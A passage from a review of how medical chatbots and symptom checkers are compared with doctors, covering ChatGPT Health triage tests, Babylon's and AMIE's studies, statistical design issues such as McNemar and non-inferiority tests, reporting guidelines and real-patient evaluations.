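The prompts required ChatGPT Health to rely only on the information in the message, choose one of four letters, state its confidence and explain itself in at most 150 words. It had to choose a letter even when it would normally ask a question. The letters made the scoring unambiguous but ruled out conditional advice such as "go to hospital if the inhaler doesn't help within the hour".

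An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that the test was, if anything, easy, because real users leave out symptoms that the vignettes included. Both points have merit, because the prompts gave the chatbot better information than most patients would but did not let it ask for more.

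In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much the format mattered by giving the basic version of each of the 60 vignettes to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in four formats. (Coiera, who criticised Babylon's study in 2018, is one of the four authors.) For two of the formats, they had a language model rewrite the vignettes in a patient's words without changing the facts, and a physician checked the results.

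| Format | Under-triage on the four emergency vignettes | Within the accepted range, all 60 vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 16.7% | 81.8% |
| Original wording, free answer | 35.4% | 80.6% |
| Patient's wording, free answer | 50.0% | 78.7% |
| Patient's wording, one letter | 20.8% | 84.4% |

The models did worst on emergencies when they could answer freely, the opposite of what OpenAI's objection would suggest. Changing the format could triple the under-triage rate.

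Much of this seems to come from converting written advice into letters on the urgency scale. When the patient with ketoacidosis described only symptoms, the models typically said to check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't measure them. The two language models used as judges were told to score only the main recommendation, and they often scored this advice as "within 24–48 hours". The scale has no level for "today". Babylon's scale, which includes a GP visit within six hours, would have fitted the advice better.

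Fraile Navarro and colleagues caution that each format produced a new answer, so the models may really have given less urgent advice in prose, and the study can't separate that from the effect of the scoring. In an earlier version of their paper, they had blamed the forced letter choices, based on 17 scenarios of their own. In that test, Gemini 3.1 Pro sent an asthma patient to the emergency department in none of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could write freely. The original vignettes showed the opposite pattern, and the researchers withdrew the general claim.

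The retest doesn't refute the 51.6% figure either, because it didn't include ChatGPT Health and left out the variants with worried or reassuring relatives and obstacles to care. ChatGPT Health had made one error on the basic versions of the four emergency vignettes, and that 25% error rate is a fairer comparison with the six models' 16.7%.

The asthma problem did persist. When the patient gave only symptoms, the six models sent him to the emergency department in 4 of 12 responses to the original prompt, and did no better in any other format. However, the physician who audited the retest didn't think the emergency department was the only defensible answer. If doctors disagree about this patient, some of the models' apparent error may come from the answer key. Testing a group of doctors on the same prompts would help settle this, and would also show whether they score higher than 51.6%.

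OpenAI has since published a comparison of its models with doctors, though not on these vignettes. In *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), it reports that physicians reviewed 3,500 answers to health conversations, written either by its models or by other physicians with unlimited time and internet access. The reviewers found that GPT-5.5 Instant missed danger signs or a needed referral less often than the physicians who wrote answers. This suggests progress since January, but OpenAI ran the comparison itself, and the announcement does not include an under-triage rate for emergencies.

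All of these tests score a single reply. *CARE-Bench* (2026) objects that this can't show whether a system changes its advice as the patient reveals more. In the retest, 60% of the free answers depended on something the patient had yet to check or report, and 37% included a direct question. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose writing the patient's replies in advance, letting the model ask its questions, and scoring its final advice. Doctors could take the same test, starting from the same opening message.

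## Allocating cases and testing differences

In June 2018 Babylon announced that its software had scored 81% on questions for the British GP exam, where the average pass mark over five years was 72%. No doctors took the same test. Postelnicu reported in *Researchers question Babylon claims that its system beat doctors at RCGP exam* that the company used publicly available practice questions because the college that sets the exam doesn't publish past papers. The pass mark is also the minimum needed to pass, not a typical doctor's score. Coiera added in *Paper Review* that the software got credit if the right diagnosis was anywhere in its top three, whereas exam candidates presumably had to give one answer.

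Babylon's role-play study avoided these faults by having doctors and software diagnose the same simulated patients. But it didn't give every doctor the same cases, and it didn't test whether the differences it found were larger than chance would produce.

### Who sees which cases

If participants see different cases, the better one can get the lower score. For example, a doctor who happens to get mostly easy cases could outscore better software that has to take every case.

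| | Easy cases | Hard cases | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 36 of 40 (90%) | 7 of 10 (70%) | 43 of 50 (86%) |
| Software | 46 of 50 (92%) | 36 of 50 (72%) | 82 of 100 (82%) |

The software is better on both kinds of case but four points worse overall.

In the role-play study, the software was tested on all 100 vignettes and each doctor on between 47 and 78. Baker and colleagues describe the cases as identical for the software and the doctors, but give no rule that explains why each doctor had fewer. Coiera worried that the easy cases might have gone only to the software.

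The published numbers make that unlikely. At most four doctors took part in each round, so 100 vignettes allowed at most 400 consultations with doctors, and 396 took place. Even if all four missing consultations belonged to the same vignette, doctors saw the other 99. Some doctors probably saw more vignettes than others because of the rota. If each of the four rounds covered about 25 vignettes, a doctor who worked two rounds would see about 50 and one who worked three would see about 75. Five of the doctors saw 47 to 51 vignettes, and the other two saw 70 and 78.

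The doctors' individual scores are still hard to compare with the software's. Doctor C found the right disease in 45 of 48 cases, or 93.8%, but the published tables don't show how the software did on those 48. Scoring the software separately on each doctor's cases would have taken almost no extra work.

Coiera recommended giving every participant the same cases in a different random order. The order matters because doctors get tired and get used to the format. If every doctor sees the same cases at the end of the day, tiredness will make those cases look harder for doctors than they are. Separate random orders spread these effects over all the cases.

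This takes a lot of time when each case is a live consultation. At the 9.3 minutes that doctors averaged in the study of AMIE by video, 100 consultations would take one doctor more than 15 hours, not counting any forms. So Google's researchers gave each case to only one doctor. In the text study, Tu and colleagues chose that doctor at random from those available, and the 20 doctors averaged about eight cases each. This is fair to the doctors as a group, because AMIE faced the same 159 patients. But it can't distinguish a weak doctor from one who drew hard cases. Having several doctors see each case, as Babylon did, makes it easier to tell them apart.

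### One weak doctor

Coiera noticed that leaving out Doctor B, the weakest of Babylon's seven doctors, changed the result. The table shows his calculation redone with the figures from the journal version. It also shows the result without Doctor C, who had the highest recall and F1.

| | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven doctors | 83.9% | 43.6% | 57.0% |
| Without Doctor B | 87.3% | 44.7% | 58.7% |
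| Without Doctor C | 82.3% | 41.9% | 55.1% |
| Babylon's software | 80.0% | 44.4% | 57.1% |

Excluding Doctor B, the doctors score higher than the software on all three measures, though by only 0.3 points on precision. Excluding Doctor C, the software scores higher than the doctors on precision and F1.

Neither test is fair, because someone chooses whom to leave out after seeing the scores. Patients also see weak doctors, so an average that excludes those doctors overstates the quality of care people get. Researchers can exclude doctors fairly if they set the rule beforehand, such as dropping anyone who can't use the software after two practice sessions.

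Doctor B found the disease in 50 of 78 cases, while a doctor with the others' average recall would have found it in about 68. That gap is too large to be bad luck. Hard cases are also unlikely to explain it, because Doctor E's recall was 90.0% and, if the rota worked as suggested above, Doctors B and E each worked three of the four rounds and so shared at least two. Doctor B may have been weaker at diagnosis or less comfortable with role-play.

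The recalculation is more useful as a warning about small samples. Doctor B alone lowered the doctors' average recall by 3.3 points, almost as much as the 3.9-point gap between that average and the software's recall. Leaving Doctor B out would also make the average look more precise than it is. The published 95% confidence interval for the doctors' recall, 75.6% to 92.3%, would shrink to roughly 82% to 92%.

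### Testing the same cases in pairs

Baker and colleagues give no confidence interval for the software, but the standard 95% interval for 80 right answers out of 100 is about 71% to 87%. A different 100 vignettes of the same kind could easily have put the software above the doctors' average or well below it.

When a doctor and a machine diagnose the same cases, say 100 patients, comparing two such intervals wastes information. A case that both get right, or both get wrong, doesn't help to show which is better.

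| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine right** | 70 | 12 |
| **Machine wrong** | 8 | 10 |

The machine scores 82% and the doctor 78%. McNemar's test uses only the 20 cases where one was right and the other wrong, which split 12 to 8 in the machine's favour. If the two were equally good, each of these cases would be like a coin toss, and 20 tosses split at least this unevenly about half the time. That probability is the p-value, here 0.50, so the result is compatible with chance. The split would have to be at least 15 to 5 for the p-value to fall below the usual limit of 0.05.

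The 95% confidence interval for the machine's four-point lead runs from about −5 to +13 points. If the two had seen different sets of 100 patients, the interval would be wider, from about −7 to +15, because differences in case difficulty would add to the uncertainty.

A rough formula gives the number of shared cases needed to detect a real difference:

cases needed ≈ 7.85 × share of cases where only one is right ÷ (true gap)²

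The 7.85 corresponds to a significance limit of 0.05 and 80% power, meaning the study would detect the gap four times out of five. If the true gap is four points and exactly one side is right in 20% of cases, the study needs 7.85 × 0.20 ÷ 0.04², or roughly 980 cases. A study with 100 cases would miss that gap more than five times out of six. For a ten-point gap, about 160 cases would be enough, close to the 159 that Tu and colleagues used.

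Most role-play studies couldn't afford 980 cases, so they can detect large differences between software and doctors but can't show whether software is slightly better or slightly worse. Researchers can run a pilot to estimate how often only the software or only the doctor is right, then calculate the smallest difference they can detect within their budget.

### Doctors are a sample too

A test that counts only cases addresses only whether these particular doctors would do better or worse than the software on other cases of the same kind. Readers usually want to know about doctors in general, so the number of doctors also matters.

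In Babylon's study, the seven doctors' recall had a standard deviation of about 8.6 percentage points, after allowing for chance variation from the limited number of cases. Even if each doctor had seen thousands of patients, the average of seven such doctors would have a margin of error of about eight points either way. With 28 doctors, it would be about three. Beyond a certain point, adding another doctor therefore improves precision more than adding another case.

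The same problem affects studies that give each doctor a handful of cases. Nagda and colleagues compared AMIE's video consultations with the doctors' case by case, but their tests didn't account for the fact that only ten doctors had carried out the 100 human consultations. Two consultations by the same doctor tend to resemble each other, so the second adds less information than a consultation by someone new. If differences between doctors account for 5% of the variation in results, roughly what Babylon's figures suggest, and each doctor sees ten cases, then

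effective number of consultations = 100 ÷ [1 + (10 − 1) × 0.05] ≈ 69

AMIE's lead on the overall checklist, 83% to 68%, would very probably remain statistically significant after such a correction, since its p-value was about one in a billion. Its lead in naming the right diagnosis first, 91% to 77%, might not, since its p-value was 0.039.

Mixed models deal with this by estimating the variation among cases and among doctors at the same time. A simple one is

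log-odds of a right answer = overall level + software effect + case effect + doctor effect

The log-odds expresses a probability on a scale where effects can be added. The model treats the cases and the doctors as random samples from all possible cases and all possible doctors. If doctors vary a lot, the margin of error around the software effect grows. The model also works with unequal numbers of cases per doctor, so Babylon could have used it.

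Radiologists have faced the same problem for decades, because several of them often read the same scans. Their multi-reader, multi-case methods account for both sources of variation too. In one version, which uses resampling, a computer takes a study with seven doctors and 100 cases, draws seven doctors and 100 cases from it at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the gap between the doctors and the software. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. In Babylon's study, about a third of the draws would leave out Doctor B and about a quarter would include Doctor B more than once. The interval would then reflect how much the result depends on one doctor, and nobody would have to decide whether to keep that doctor in the study.

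No method can make up for having very few doctors in a study. Shah and colleagues adjusted their results for the case and the patient actor, but not for which of the three doctors took the consultation. With only three doctors, a statistical model could barely estimate how much doctors vary. The results therefore show only how AI co-clinician compared with those three.

Software needs different treatment because a study usually tests one version, rather than a random sample of programs. But a language model's answers vary from run to run, so researchers should run each case several times and include that variation in the analysis.

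### When "no difference" means "no worse"

A study with too few cases can easily find no significant difference between a good doctor and a bad program. To show that software is no worse than doctors, researchers need a non-inferiority test. They choose a margin, the largest shortfall they would accept, and then calculate a confidence interval for the software's score minus the doctors' score. They conclude that the software is non-inferior only if the whole interval lies above the negative of the margin.

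In the example with 12 cases against 8, the interval ran from −4.7 to +12.7 points. The machine just passes with a margin of five points but fails with a margin of three. Researchers have to fix the margin before they see the data, because it can decide the result.

Researchers should base the non-inferiority margin, the largest acceptable shortfall in the software's accuracy, on what that shortfall would mean for patients. A patient who can reach software at midnight, but would wait two weeks for a doctor, might accept slightly less accurate advice about a rash. Few people would accept up to five more missed emergencies in every hundred, which a five-point margin for recognising emergencies would allow. Stricter margins require more cases. If the software and the doctors are equally accurate and only one side is right in 20% of cases, a five-point margin needs about 630 cases for 80% power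 and a three-point margin about 1,740. The choice of doctors also matters, because being no worse than a weak group is a low standard.

Google's papers use "non-inferior" loosely. Tu and colleagues report that AMIE was better than the doctors on most rating scales and "non-inferior on the rest", but their methods set no non-inferiority margin. One of the remaining scales, about acknowledging mistakes, was based on only 46 of the 159 cases. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, a later AMIE study, also describes AMIE's plans as non-inferior without setting a margin. The label is plausible for the overall plan, which specialists rated appropriate in 95% of AMIE's first visits and 72% of the doctors'. It is less secure for avoiding inappropriate tests at the third visit, where AMIE scored 88% and the doctors 90%. If exactly one of the two did well in 16 of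 the 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval would run from AMIE being about ten points worse to six points better.

Shah and colleagues' use of "statistically non-inferior" is harder to defend. They apply the term to communication and counselling, where AI co-clinician scored 75.00% and the doctors 91.67%. That 17-point shortfall is larger than any sensible non-inferiority margin, even before allowing for uncertainty. The data don't establish non-inferiority, though they may also have been insufficient to show that the software was worse.

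*A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots* handles a similar result better. It put 61 questions about bacterial vaginosis to five chatbots and detected no overall difference in safety, but it notes that the confidence intervals were wide and that the result doesn't establish "equivalent safety".

### Fifty-eight rating scales

In the text study, specialists rated AMIE and the doctors on 32 scales and patient actors rated them on 26. If there were no real differences, testing all 58 scales at a significance threshold of 0.05 would produce about three significant results on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 95%.

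The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance limit by the number of tests. With 58 tests, a p-value would have to be below about 0.0009. This makes even one false alarm unlikely, but it also misses many real differences. Tu and colleagues instead controlled the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant. The usual method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own limit. With five tests, it might look like this.

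| Rank | P-value | Limit (rank ÷ 5 × 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.025 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.05 |

The method finds the last row whose p-value is within its limit, here the fourth, and accepts that result and every one above it. Bonferroni's correction would accept only the first.

After correction, AMIE was significantly ahead on 55 of the 58 scales, which is too many to explain by chance. But the correction doesn't make them 55 separate pieces of evidence, because the same impression can affect several scales. A rater who likes AMIE's long, courteous replies may rate it higher for empathy, clarity and respect.

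Shah and colleagues compared AI co-clinician with the doctors on 14 general criteria and seven case-specific ones, and they report no correction for multiple comparisons in their statistical methods. If there were no real differences, 21 tests at the usual 5% level would still produce about one false positive on average. This matters little for the large gap in physical examination, but a difference on any single criterion that only just reached significance is weak evidence.

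Naming one main outcome in advance does more than any correction, and the other scales can then help explain the main result.

### The *Lancet* letter and Babylon's reply

Coiera and two colleagues set out his criticisms of Babylon in a letter to *The Lancet* in November 2018, *Safety of patient-facing digital symptom checkers* (Fraser, Coiera and Wong, 2018). They praised the company for publishing a fairly detailed description of its system, but concluded that the study offered no convincing evidence that the software could outperform doctors in any realistic situation. They also saw "a possibility that it might perform significantly worse", according to Digital Health's *Review says Babylon’s AI claims lack ‘convincing evidence’* (2018). They wrote that it was impossible to know how the software would perform with a larger, randomised set of cases or with patients entering their own symptoms.

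Babylon's chief scientist, Saurabh Johri, replied that this was a pilot study, meant as a first comparison using summary figures, not a detailed statistical analysis. He noted that it used more than twice as many vignettes as the 2015 Harvard audit. He also said that all the doctors were registered and regularly saw real patients, and that even with Doctor B excluded, the software performed similarly to Doctors A and D.

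Johri was right that Doctor B belonged in the study. The comparison with Doctors A and D is accurate but selective, because both scored below the average of the remaining six on all three measures. Using 100 vignettes instead of 45 reduces the uncertainty about cases but not about the seven doctors.

The pilot defence is unconvincing because the company claimed more than a pilot can show. Johri said that Babylon had never meant to claim superiority over doctors in natural settings. But Postelnicu reported that a spokesperson had told *The Times* that the chatbot performed "on par with doctors" under test conditions. That claim of equivalence needs a margin and a test. *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors*, the 2018 paper, also hypothesised that the software would "compare favourably" with doctors, but it attached no number to the hypothesis, so almost any result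 could support it.

Johri said a larger, real-world study was under way. The 2020 journal article again reported the June 2018 role-play and still called for real-world research.

### Reporting guidelines and registration

Fraser and colleagues called for guidelines on evaluating such software, to serve as the basis for regulation. Several now exist, but most cover how to report a study rather than how to design one.

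The reporting checklist that best fits chatbot studies is CHART. In *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*, Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025) describe surveying 531 people and then settling the checklist's contents with a panel of 48 experts. Researchers using its 12 items and 39 sub-items should report the exact model, how they wrote the prompts, the dates of the queries, how they defined the right answers, the sample size, the analysis and the protocol. In a review of 137 earlier studies, fewer than 40% reported key details such as the date of the queries or the number of prompts.

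CHART covers only generative AI, so it wouldn't apply to a hand-built checker like Babylon's. It also excludes randomised trials and studies that follow patients over time. Until extensions appear, Huo and colleagues advise using CHART with the guideline for the relevant study type.

Other guidelines cover parts of the gap:

- STARD-AI, published in 2025, is for studies of diagnostic accuracy. It asks where the data came from, who labelled them and how the researchers tested the system on outside data, according to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*.
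- SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI are for the protocols and the results of randomised trials. They add 15 and 14 items to the standard checklists, including the software version, the handling of input data and an analysis of errors, as *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* explains.
- DECIDE-AI is for early, small-scale use of AI in clinics.

None of these reporting guidelines fully fits a randomised crossover study with patient actors, like the AMIE studies. The best way to report one is to combine CHART with CONSORT-AI, and to use STARD-AI for the diagnostic results.

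QUADAS-C is the closest fit for assessing the study design itself. Reviewers use it to assess the risk of bias in studies that compare two or more diagnostic tests, which can include a model and a clinician. According to *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging*, they check whether both received the same cases or a random allocation of them, and whether those interpreting one test knew the results of the other. Researchers could benefit from answering these questions before they start a study.

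Registering a study means filing its plan in a public, dated record before collecting data. Leading medical journals require this for clinical trials that measure patients' health, but a study with actors usually falls outside that rule. Researchers can still register one voluntarily, for example on the Open Science Framework, a free public archive. In the bacterial vaginosis study, the researchers report that they settled their criteria and statistical methods before scoring the answers, but they didn't register them, so readers can't check the timing against a public record.

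The registered plan for a comparison with doctors should specify the main outcome, the non-inferiority margin, the number of cases and doctors, and the rule for allocating cases. It should also give the conditions for excluding a doctor or repeating a failed consultation. Such a plan would have settled how to treat Doctor B before anyone saw the scores.

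## Lay users and real patients

Patients in role-play studies follow a script written by someone who knew which facts mattered. People who fall ill at home may not mention that a headache came on within seconds, because they don't know a doctor would want that detail. They may also misunderstand sound advice or be too worried to believe it. Some have several illnesses with overlapping symptoms, and others never get a diagnosis.

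Real patients also change their story, which actors in simulated consultations are not allowed to do. Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, found that some patients at an online clinic gave the intake program and the doctor different accounts of their breathing. When Brodeur and colleagues tested AMIE on real patients, two turned out to want help with a different problem from the one they had booked the appointment for.

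### Chatbots alone and in people's hands

The Oxford-led study *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) also used written cases, but gave them to members of the public. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right level of urgency for each, from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could explain each scenario.

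The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a different chatbot: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Each participant read one or two scenarios. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants then chose a level of urgency and named the conditions behind their choice. Each group produced 600 responses.

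The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often each model on its own named at least one relevant condition and chose the right urgency, and how often a relevant condition came up when a participant used it.

| | Relevant condition, model alone | Relevant condition mentioned in a participant's chat | Right urgency, model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
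| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The participants' own final answers were much worse. Each chatbot group named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases and chose the right urgency in at most 44.2%. The control group chose the right urgency about as often and named a relevant condition significantly more often, in 47% of cases according to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the cases were.

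The study had no group of doctors, so it can't show whether a doctor would have learned more from the same people. It shows that a chatbot's score on complete cases can be a very poor predictor of what its users will conclude. Command R+ was the weakest model at naming conditions on its own, but its chats with users mentioned a relevant condition most often. The differences between the models' chats were small enough to be due to chance.

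### Where the information was lost

On average, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when they read the scenario, but one came up in only about 69% of the chats, a drop of 26 points. Participants' final answers included a relevant condition at least 34 points less often than the chats did, so more than half of the total loss came after a relevant condition had already come up.

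To study the first loss, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and participants added symptoms later in only seven of those. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which led the model to a narrow answer. The models also made mistakes. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told they needed emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

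Participants also lost accuracy when choosing among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they picked out the relevant suggestions barely better than chance. Some of the gap may also come from the scoring, which favours longer lists because one relevant condition was enough for a correct answer. A model answering alone may well list more conditions than a person does.

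The setting could have made the task easier or harder than in real life. Participants had every relevant fact in writing, unlike a sick person. But they had no symptoms of their own to check when the chatbot asked something new. Some may also not have tried very hard, since they had £2.25 at stake instead of their health.

When a language model replaced the participants, most of the problem didn't show up in the results. The simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and their scores didn't predict which scenarios real people would find difficult to diagnose. This is another reason not to rely on simulated patients in a main comparison.

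The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, so the models are now more than two years old. No one seems to have repeated the study with newer models and human users. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested newer models on patient-style messages, but a language model wrote them and no person had to act on the replies. Newer models would almost certainly score higher on the scenarios without human users. Whether their users would do better depends on whether the models ask for missing facts and make the most important advice hard to overlook.

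Some evidence suggests that asking for missing facts helps. In the SymptomAI study, where people described their own symptoms, the agents that led the interview were more accurate than the one that left it to the user, and the choice of questions made little difference. A relevant diagnosis was among the first five in 77.5% of cases when the agent followed standard medical-school questions and in 72.1% when it chose its own, a difference that was not significant. But Breda and colleagues scored the agent's list, not what people understood from it, so the study addresses only the first of the two losses.

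### Finding the right answer for a real patient

Studies of real patients are not new. The 2022 systematic review that called for researchers to publish their vignettes, *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools*, covered ten studies and 48 symptom checkers, all from before the current chatbots. Breda and colleagues cite it as one source for their figure of 20% to 40% for the diagnostic accuracy of such checkers. The more lasting problem in these studies is deciding what was wrong with the patients.

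Suppose a doctor and a program each assess 100 patients. The easiest way to score them is to use the treating doctor's diagnosis as the right answer, but the doctor then scores 100 out of 100, even if some of those diagnoses are wrong.

| | Program right | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor right** | 72 | 8 |
| **Doctor wrong** | 13 | 7 |

The program is right about 85 patients and the doctor about 80. But if the doctor's diagnosis is the standard, the doctor scores 100% and the program scores 72%, plus a percentage point for each time both made the same mistake in the last seven cases. The 13 patients whom only the program diagnosed correctly count as its errors.

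The comparison can also be biased in the program's favor. If the doctor reads the program's suggestions first and adopts some of them, the program is scored partly against its own suggestions.

Test results are more objective, but doctors choose the tests. A doctor who suspects pneumonia orders a chest X-ray, which may confirm it. If only the program flagged a possible blood clot in the lung, there may be no scan to confirm it. Later medical records can show that a first diagnosis was wrong, but they don't cover people who recover at home or go elsewhere. Following up patients by phone reaches more of them, but a cough that clears up in a week could have had several causes.

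A panel of doctors can weigh all this evidence together. The panel should not know what the program suggested or, ideally, what the treating doctor first diagnosed. Hiding the doctor's diagnosis is hard when the doctor wrote the notes, and a panel that reads a confident note will often agree with it.

The SymptomAI study used as its standard the diagnosis that participants said a health professional had given them. Only 1,228 of the 13,917 participants reported one, and people who never sought care had none to report. According to Google's own summary of the study, some participants may have described their symptoms after years of living with a chronic illness, which Breda and colleagues could not control for. Someone who has had migraines for ten years knows what to mention, which makes the diagnosis easier for anyone reading the conversation.

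Donner-Banzhoff, Schaefer and colleagues (*Symptom checkers*, 2026) looked at the studies in earlier systematic reviews and found nine that used real people and weren't restricted to one kind of complaint. Seven of the nine recruited patients at healthcare facilities and took the diagnoses from their records. Those patients had already decided that they needed professional help, which is the decision a symptom checker is supposed to inform. The researchers recommend recruiting people before they fall ill, having them record every episode of symptoms, following up all of them and giving the results to a panel.

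Such a study would have to be very large. Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues assume that one in 200 episodes is an acute, life-threatening illness. They would need 310 of these cases to estimate a checker's accuracy on them to within about five percentage points, which means studying 62,000 episodes. At the same rate, a study of 100 people would have a 61% chance of including no emergencies.

Testing checkers on an unselected group of users also shows how often excessive caution sends people to a doctor unnecessarily, which is easy to miss in a set of cases weighted towards serious disease. The researchers cite studies in which checkers recommended professional care in about 85% of episodes. At that rate, if 200 of 1,000 episodes need such care and the checker catches 180 of them, it also sends 670 people to a doctor unnecessarily and correctly tells only 130 of the remaining 800 to look after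 themselves.

### AMIE before urgent-care visits

Brodeur and colleagues tested AMIE at a primary care clinic of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston, between April and November 2025. Patients with an urgent-care appointment first had a text chat with AMIE, up to five days ahead. A doctor watched every chat through screen sharing, ready to step in. AMIE took a history and told the patient about possible diagnoses to discuss at the appointment. The clinic then tried to get the transcript and a summary to the clinician before the visit. (Of the 100 patients, 62 were due to see a senior doctor, 26 a resident and 12 a nurse practitioner.)

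One hundred patients completed the chat and 98 of them attended their appointment. Eight weeks later, three doctors who hadn't seen AMIE's output reviewed the medical records and settled on a final diagnosis. AMIE had listed it, or something very close, first in 56% of cases, in the top three in 75% and somewhere in its list in 90%.

The study doesn't give the same figures for the clinicians, and such figures would have been hard to interpret. A test had confirmed the diagnosis for only 46 patients. For the other 52, the diagnosis was presumptive, and was often what the clinician had concluded at the visit. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat lower when a test had confirmed the diagnosis, but the difference wasn't significant.

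For the comparison, three doctors instead rated each side's diagnoses and management plan, after the researchers had disguised the source.

| Rated by blinded doctors | Result |
|---|---|
| Quality of the list of diagnoses | No significant difference (p = 0.6) |
| Appropriateness of the plan | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Safety of the plan | No significant difference (p = 1.0) |
| Practicality of the plan | Clinicians better (p = 0.003) |
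| Cost-effectiveness of the plan | Clinicians better (p = 0.004) |

The first three rows don't establish that AMIE was as good, because the study had 98 patients and no non-inferiority margin. The conditions were also very different, mostly in the clinicians' favour. Clinicians could examine the patient and read the medical record, while AMIE had only the chat. They could also read AMIE's list of diagnoses, so the study compared AMIE with clinicians who were often using its output. Clinicians returned 60 surveys, and in 16 they reported having no chance to look at AMIE's material. In 57% of the other 44, the clinician thought that the material had probably or definitely changed what they did.

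The comparison may have put the clinicians at a disadvantage. AMIE wrote its plan for the study, whereas the researchers took the clinicians' diagnoses and plans from the patients' charts, where busy people write what the next reader needs and leave out much of their reasoning.

The supervising doctors never had to stop a chat for any of the four reasons set in advance, which included a risk of harm and severe distress. They commented three times, once to ask about further symptoms to rule out an emergency, once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's mistake of treating a past operation as upcoming.

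This is encouraging, but no stops in 100 chats is compatible with a true stop rate of up to about 3.6%. The patients were also fairly low-risk. Clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnant women and people with mental health complaints. Participants needed a computer and a single main complaint, and they tended to be younger than the clinic's other urgent-care patients. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that the study did not test whether AMIE can send a real patient to the emergency department when necessary.

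Because every patient used AMIE, the study can't show whether using it made their care better or worse. It does offer a rare check on the earlier role-play studies, because the researchers asked patients some of the questions that actors had answered in them. Patients' ratings tended to be lower than the actors', especially for trust. Fewer than half of the patients thought AMIE would keep their information confidential, and fewer than half thought it seemed honest and trustworthy. It is unsurprising that actors worried less about confidentiality, since they weren't sharing their own medical information.

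### AI and doctors at a virtual clinic

Zeltzer and colleagues compared AI with doctors on 461 visits to Cedars-Sinai Connect, an online urgent-care service in the United States, in June and July 2024. The AI came from K Health, which also made one of the eight apps in the 2020 comparison. It combines machine-learning models with rules from medical guidelines and is not one of the newer chatbots. Patients answered about 25 questions in five minutes. The AI then used their answers and medical records to suggest diagnoses, prescriptions, tests and referrals, and a doctor saw the patient by video.

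The screen showed doctors a summary of the patient's answers first, and they had to scroll down to see the AI's recommendations. Nobody recorded whether they did. If many doctors read and followed the recommendations, the doctors and the AI would look more alike than they really are.

The sample favoured the AI. The researchers included only respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye and dental complaints, because earlier work had shown that the AI was accurate on them. They also left out 133 of the 639 visits with complete records because the AI had withheld its recommendations, which it does when it can't tell whether a patient needs the emergency department. The doctors had to treat those patients anyway. This is reasonable for testing the recommendations the AI does give, but the results don't cover the fifth of patients whose urgency was hardest to judge.

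The AI and the doctor agreed on everything in 262 of the 461 visits. Experienced physicians reviewed a random 85 of these and all 199 visits with some disagreement, and the results were weighted to represent all 461. Two physicians read each patient's answers and the transcript of the video visit, then separately rated the AI's and the doctor's decisions as optimal, reasonable, inadequate or potentially harmful. When their ratings were more than one level apart, a third physician joined them to discuss the case.

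| | AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 77.1% | 67.1% |
| Potentially harmful | 2.8% | 4.6% |
| Rated better than the other side | 20.8% | 11.3% |

The reviewers knew from the format which recommendations came from the AI. K Health paid for the study, and its employees helped carry out the reviews. A small reviewer preference for the AI could account for part of its lead. Agreement between reviewers was high (kappa 0.76), but this was for final scores, which they settled after discussing the difficult cases. More than half of the visits with disagreement had needed a third reviewer.

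Most of the AI's lead came from visits for urinary symptoms, where reviewers preferred the AI in 40.8% of cases and the doctor in 9.2%. For respiratory symptoms, the figures were much closer, at 15.9% and 11.7%. By these percentages, urinary visits made up about a fifth of the sample but two-thirds of the AI's net advantage. Reviewers often criticized the doctors for prescribing treatment without ordering the recommended tests, such as a urine culture for someone with repeated infections.

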